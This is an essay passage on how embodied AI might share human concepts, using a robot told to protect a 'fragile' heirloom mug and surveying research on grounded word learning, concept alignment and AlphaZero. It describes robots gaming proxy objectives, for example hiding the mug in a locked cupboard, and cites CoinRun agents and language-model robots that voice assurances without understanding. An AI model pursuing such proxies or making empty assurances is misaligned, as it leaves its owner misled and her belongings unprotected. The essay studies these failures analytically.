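Suppose only the cheap tumbler and the grandmother's mug are on the table. The robot will protect the tumbler, but the owner almost certainly meant the mug. The robot is right in the dictionary sense of "fragile", and she chose her word badly. A friend who knew about her grandmother would still have understood her, because nobody asks for special care with a tumbler that costs almost nothing to replace. The robot has a good concept of fragility but lacks common ground with her about the mug.

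Setting the penalty for each breakage to the object's price wouldn't help. If a similar mug costs 3, the robot's expected loss for it would be 0.6, lower than for the cheap tumbler. The original penalty, which is the same for every breakage, also gives the robot no reason to distinguish "breaks easily" from "likely to lose points", much as the CoinRun agents had no reason to distinguish the coin from the end of the level.

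The robot could also misunderstand "somewhere safe." It may have learned that cups on the floor never fall, and put the mug on the floor in a corner. It would learn not to do this once somebody had stepped on a cup. Living with a toddler could teach it to put cups out of reach. It might then put the mug at the back of a locked cupboard, where it would be safe from damage but its owner couldn't find it.

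Some gaps would remain however long the robot practised with cups. If two mugs came from the same factory batch and one had belonged to the grandmother, they would still weigh the same, sound the same when tapped and break in the same way. They differ in their history, which handling them can't reveal. Trial and error would also be a poor way to learn about an heirloom, because a single error could destroy it.

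Years of handling would not teach the robot the difference, but it could learn it from people. It might notice that the owner always washes one mug by hand, or she might tell it. The quickest way is to ask. The robot could point to the tumbler and say "this one?", and she could answer "no, my grandmother's".

To know when to ask, the robot needs to represent what its owner might mean as well as what might break. A good physical model may even make the robot less likely to ask, since 0.8 against 0.2 looks like a clear answer. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025), a research plan from Meta, treats the physical world model and a "mental world model" of the user as separate things for an agent to learn. It also calls for agents to ask for clarification when they need it.

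### Learning a name from one encounter

Common ground also grows when people introduce new words. *Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow* (Hill, Tieleman and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning to learn an object's name from a single encounter. Each episode placed the agent in a simulated room with three everyday objects. When it looked directly at one, it received a sentence such as "This is a dax". The program then moved everything and told the agent to pick up a dax. The names changed in every episode, so the agent couldn't rely on those it had learned in earlier ones.

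After a billion steps of training, the best agents picked up the right object 98% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. They had a memory in which a word could call up the image that had appeared with it. They were also trained to reconstruct the images and words they received, and without that training their accuracy stayed at chance. An agent trained on 20 objects was almost as good with objects it had never seen. An agent trained with three objects in the room was right about 70% of the time when there were five (chance is 20%) and about 50% when there were eight (chance is 12.5%).

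The agent could also combine a new name with words it had learned slowly, in instructions such as "put the dax in the box". Slow word learning takes a lot of practice. The agent in *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (2017) needed thousands of episodes before it showed any sign of learning a word, mostly because it first had to learn to see and move. An agent that already knew two words learned others noticeably faster, which supports the idea that physical skills make words easier to learn.

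The results are less encouraging about shared categories. Hill and colleagues showed the agent one member of an unfamiliar category and then asked it to pick up a different member by the same name. It succeeded about 55% of the time, or 88% if its training had rewarded it for extending names in this way, using categories from a library of 3D models that people had sorted. So the agent learned some of how people categorize from experience with objects, and much of the rest from categories people had made.

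The setup also removed Quine's problem, because a name appeared only when the agent was looking straight at the object. A child has to work out which of many things a speaker means, and whether the word names the whole object, its colour or what it is doing.

### New combinations of words and movements

An instruction is often a new combination of familiar words. In *Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning of Language and Action* (2024; published in *Science Robotics* in 2025), Vijayaraghavan, Queißer and colleagues tested whether a network that learns words and movements together can handle such combinations. They recorded a robot arm grasping, moving and stacking coloured blocks, and paired each recording with a sentence such as "put green on blue". Five colours and eight verb phrases gave 40 combinations. The network learned to predict the camera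 images, the joint angles and the words.

The researchers left some combinations out of training, then gave the network those sentences and measured how far its planned images and movements were from the correct ones. They also showed it recordings of those actions and checked whether it produced the right sentence. These are some of the results, with the average number of colours the network had seen with each verb phrase.

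| Combinations in training | Colours per verb phrase | Planning error on new combinations | New combinations named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 of 40 | 4 | 0.036 | 71% |
| 16 of 40 | 2 | 0.071 | 52% |
| 12 of 15 | 4 | 0.062 | 62% |
| 12 of 30 | 2 | 0.089 | 48% |
| 3 of 9 | 1 | 0.123 | 41% |

With familiar sentences and new block positions, the planning error stayed between 0.031 and 0.041 in every condition, so the network had difficulty only with new combinations. When it failed, it usually planned a reasonable movement with the wrong block, or the wrong movement with the right one.

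Vijayaraghavan and colleagues emphasise that training on more varied tasks improves generalisation. The table suggests that the coverage of each word matters too. Training on 12 combinations worked much better when they came from a set of 15 than from a set of 30, probably because the network saw each verb phrase with twice as many colours. Similarly, it would help the cup robot learn "gently" if people used the word with many objects, because a robot that had heard it only with wine glasses might not be able to apply it to an egg.

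The network's internal codes for sentences also reflected the arm's movements. Codes for the four directions of movement were close together, codes for stacking formed another group, and "grasp" was in between. When training was varied, the arrangement was similar for every colour. This is good evidence that movement can shape a machine's representation of language. It doesn't show that the arrangement matches a person's, since the study didn't collect people's judgements.

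A program controlled the arm during the recordings, and the network learned to reproduce them rather than learning by trial and error. The researchers tested the robot's plans only as simulated images and joint angles. They warn that a real arm might not carry out the plans well, because an error of one pixel could correspond to several centimetres. The robot also had no communication partner to tell it when it had picked up the wrong block, which the researchers call a major limitation.

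*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) is about robots that explore for themselves, as infants do. *U-shaped exception-handling performance in robots* (2026), from the same Japanese institute, OIST, describes robots learning tasks in which two meanings have been swapped. Their performance rises gradually, dips suddenly and then recovers. Children's language follows a similar curve. A child who has been saying "went" may begin to say "goed" before returning to "went". If robots make mistakes that people recognise from children, people may find those mistakes easier to correct.

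### Does similarity make teaching easier?

Teaching a category by example means showing a learner a few cases and trusting it to generalise as the teacher would. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, tested whether models with more human-like representations learn better from few examples. They analysed 491 computer vision models and found a U-shaped relationship, in which the models most and least like people did well and those in between did worse. The most human-like models also performed better on misleading natural images and when the kind of image changed.

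Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that human-like representations are often sufficient for learning well from limited data, but not necessary. This partly supports the two-step argument, because a robot that groups objects as its owner does should need fewer examples from her. But the relationship is U-shaped, so making a robot's representations slightly more human-like could make it a worse learner. The study also compared image classifiers that differ in many ways besides their similarity to people, and it involved no conversation or physical action.

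Similar concepts may matter even more when a machine has to infer what people want. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system infers from someone's behaviour which rewards would explain it. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) show mathematically that a system can infer the wrong values if it ignores the concepts the person is using.

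In an invented example, a robot's owner washes her crystal glass and her grandmother's mug by hand, and puts a cheap tumbler and a plain mug in the dishwasher. A robot that classifies cups only by material sees her hand-wash one of two glass cups and one of two ceramic ones. It concludes that she doesn't mind how her cups are washed, and puts her grandmother's mug in the dishwasher. The robot observed her actions correctly, but it lacked the concept "cup she would miss", which would have let it infer that she washes those cups by hand and puts the others in the dishwasher. Rane and colleagues propose that a system should infer a person's concepts and values together, which reduces such errors.

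In the later paper *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue that people and AI systems need to align their concepts before anyone can try to align their values. That order may not always be necessary. A robot could learn to leave the mug alone by obeying "don't touch anything on this shelf", without understanding why. But it wouldn't know what to do if a guest put the mug on a different shelf.

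### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

People can also learn concepts that only a machine had. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could still predict many human chess concepts from its internal activity. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people didn't already have, and tried to teach those concepts to people.

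When AlphaZero considers a position, it compares many possible continuations. The researchers took the continuation it preferred and a worse one, and searched for a direction v in its internal activity such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ is the activity along the preferred continuation and z⁻ the activity along the worse one. They looked for directions that involved as few units as possible. A direction of this kind stands for something that AlphaZero's plan increases, such as the freedom of its pieces to move. (They reversed the inequality for plans that prevent something.) They kept only directions that contained information missing from human games and that helped another AI system to learn.

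The researchers used chess positions, rather than words, to convey each concept to four top grandmasters, including former and current world champions. Each player solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's calculations for them, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

The four players' scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42%, and 38% to 44%. Based on the number of puzzles each player saw, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles in total before the teaching and 24 of 52 afterwards. The last player solved only one more puzzle than before. The puzzles before and after teaching were different and may not have been equally hard, and there was no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's calculations. The published version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer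 in AlphaZero* (2025), says more cautiously that the results "suggest" an improvement.

The players' comments make learning more plausible than the scores alone would. One player at first found none of AlphaZero's plans in four puzzles on one concept, and afterwards found two out of four. The player could also explain that one of AlphaZero's bishop moves was clever because it provoked a pawn move that weakened the opponent's position. On another concept, giving up material to gain space, a player solved one of the first puzzles but missed a later one.

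Schut and colleagues suggest several reasons why AlphaZero plays differently from people. Human players learn rules of thumb, such as getting the king to safety early, that affect which moves they consider. They also play against people who make mistakes, so a confusing position can be a good choice. And they get tired, so they like to finish a winning game quickly, whereas AlphaZero's training contained no penalty for long games.

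The study is the best evidence here that understanding doesn't require starting with similar concepts. But the players and AlphaZero already had the same board, rules and definition of winning, and the players were among the best in the world at learning from positions. The board also showed everything that mattered to the outcome, whereas the mug didn't show its history.

In the final round, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. Schut and colleagues attribute this to overthinking or habit. Either way, a person can apparently see what a machine would do and still choose something else.

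### Instructing and supervising robots

When people and robots misunderstand each other, people currently do most of the work of fixing it. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can...* reports that one Physical Intelligence robot's success rate on an air fryer task rose from 5% to 95% after the team spent about half an hour improving how they explained the task. The robot couldn't make toast when simply asked to, but it usually managed if someone talked it through each step. The team found wording that suited the robot, so the higher success rate is stronger evidence of their understanding of the robot than of its understanding of them.

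A robot that learns during a conversation could share this work. *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (2025), which appears to describe much older research, presents an agent that learns words while a person instructs it, so the person can concentrate on whatever the agent is missing. But mistakes in the instructions mislead the agent more easily than a few errors mislead a system that learns from a large collection of examples.

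How carefully a robot should check that it has understood an instruction depends on how bad a mistake would be. It can fetch a plastic cup without asking, because a mistake wastes only a few seconds. Before moving something that can't be replaced, it should show which object it means and where it plans to put it. A spoken "yes, I'll be careful" is weaker evidence of understanding from a robot built on a language model than from a person. The model has been trained on many examples of people saying such things, and it can produce the sentence even when the arm is about to reach for the wrong object. Moving to the object and waiting for approval would be better evidence, because the movement depends on how the robot has interpreted the instruction.

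Similar concepts can make supervision harder in one respect. An owner who has watched a robot handle thin glasses carefully for a month will naturally assume that it knows what "fragile" means to her, and may trust it with a mug she treasures. She would have no such confidence in a robot that handled everything clumsily. She would learn more about the careful robot from a few cases where different meanings of "fragile" would lead it to act differently, such as a plastic cup that looks like crystal, or a cheap tumbler beside the treasured mug.

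### Why shared physics does not bring shared values

A world model gives the probability of each outcome, but an agent also needs some way to rank the outcomes. In the standard formula,

value of an action = sum over outcomes of P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

where U is how good the outcome is for the agent. Two agents can agree exactly on P and still choose differently.

Suppose carrying the grandmother's mug in a stack with other cups saves a minute, with a 2% chance of breaking it. Both the robot and the owner value the minute at 1 point. The robot loses 10 points for a breakage, so its expected loss is 0.2 and it stacks the cups. The owner would lose 500, so her expected loss is 10 and she would carry the mug separately. More practice could help both estimate the risk more accurately, but it wouldn't change how many points each loses if the mug breaks.

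The theorem about world models supports the same point, because an agent that meets its conditions must be competent at both knocking cups off a table and protecting them, depending on its goal. Similarly, a museum conservator and a vandal may understand equally well which vase will break.

Even people, who share the bodily needs behind many human values, disagree about which old mugs to keep. A robot can learn what a particular person cares about only from that person's words and behaviour, or from someone else who knows. Once it knows that the person values a mug, a good concept of fragility will help it protect the mug.
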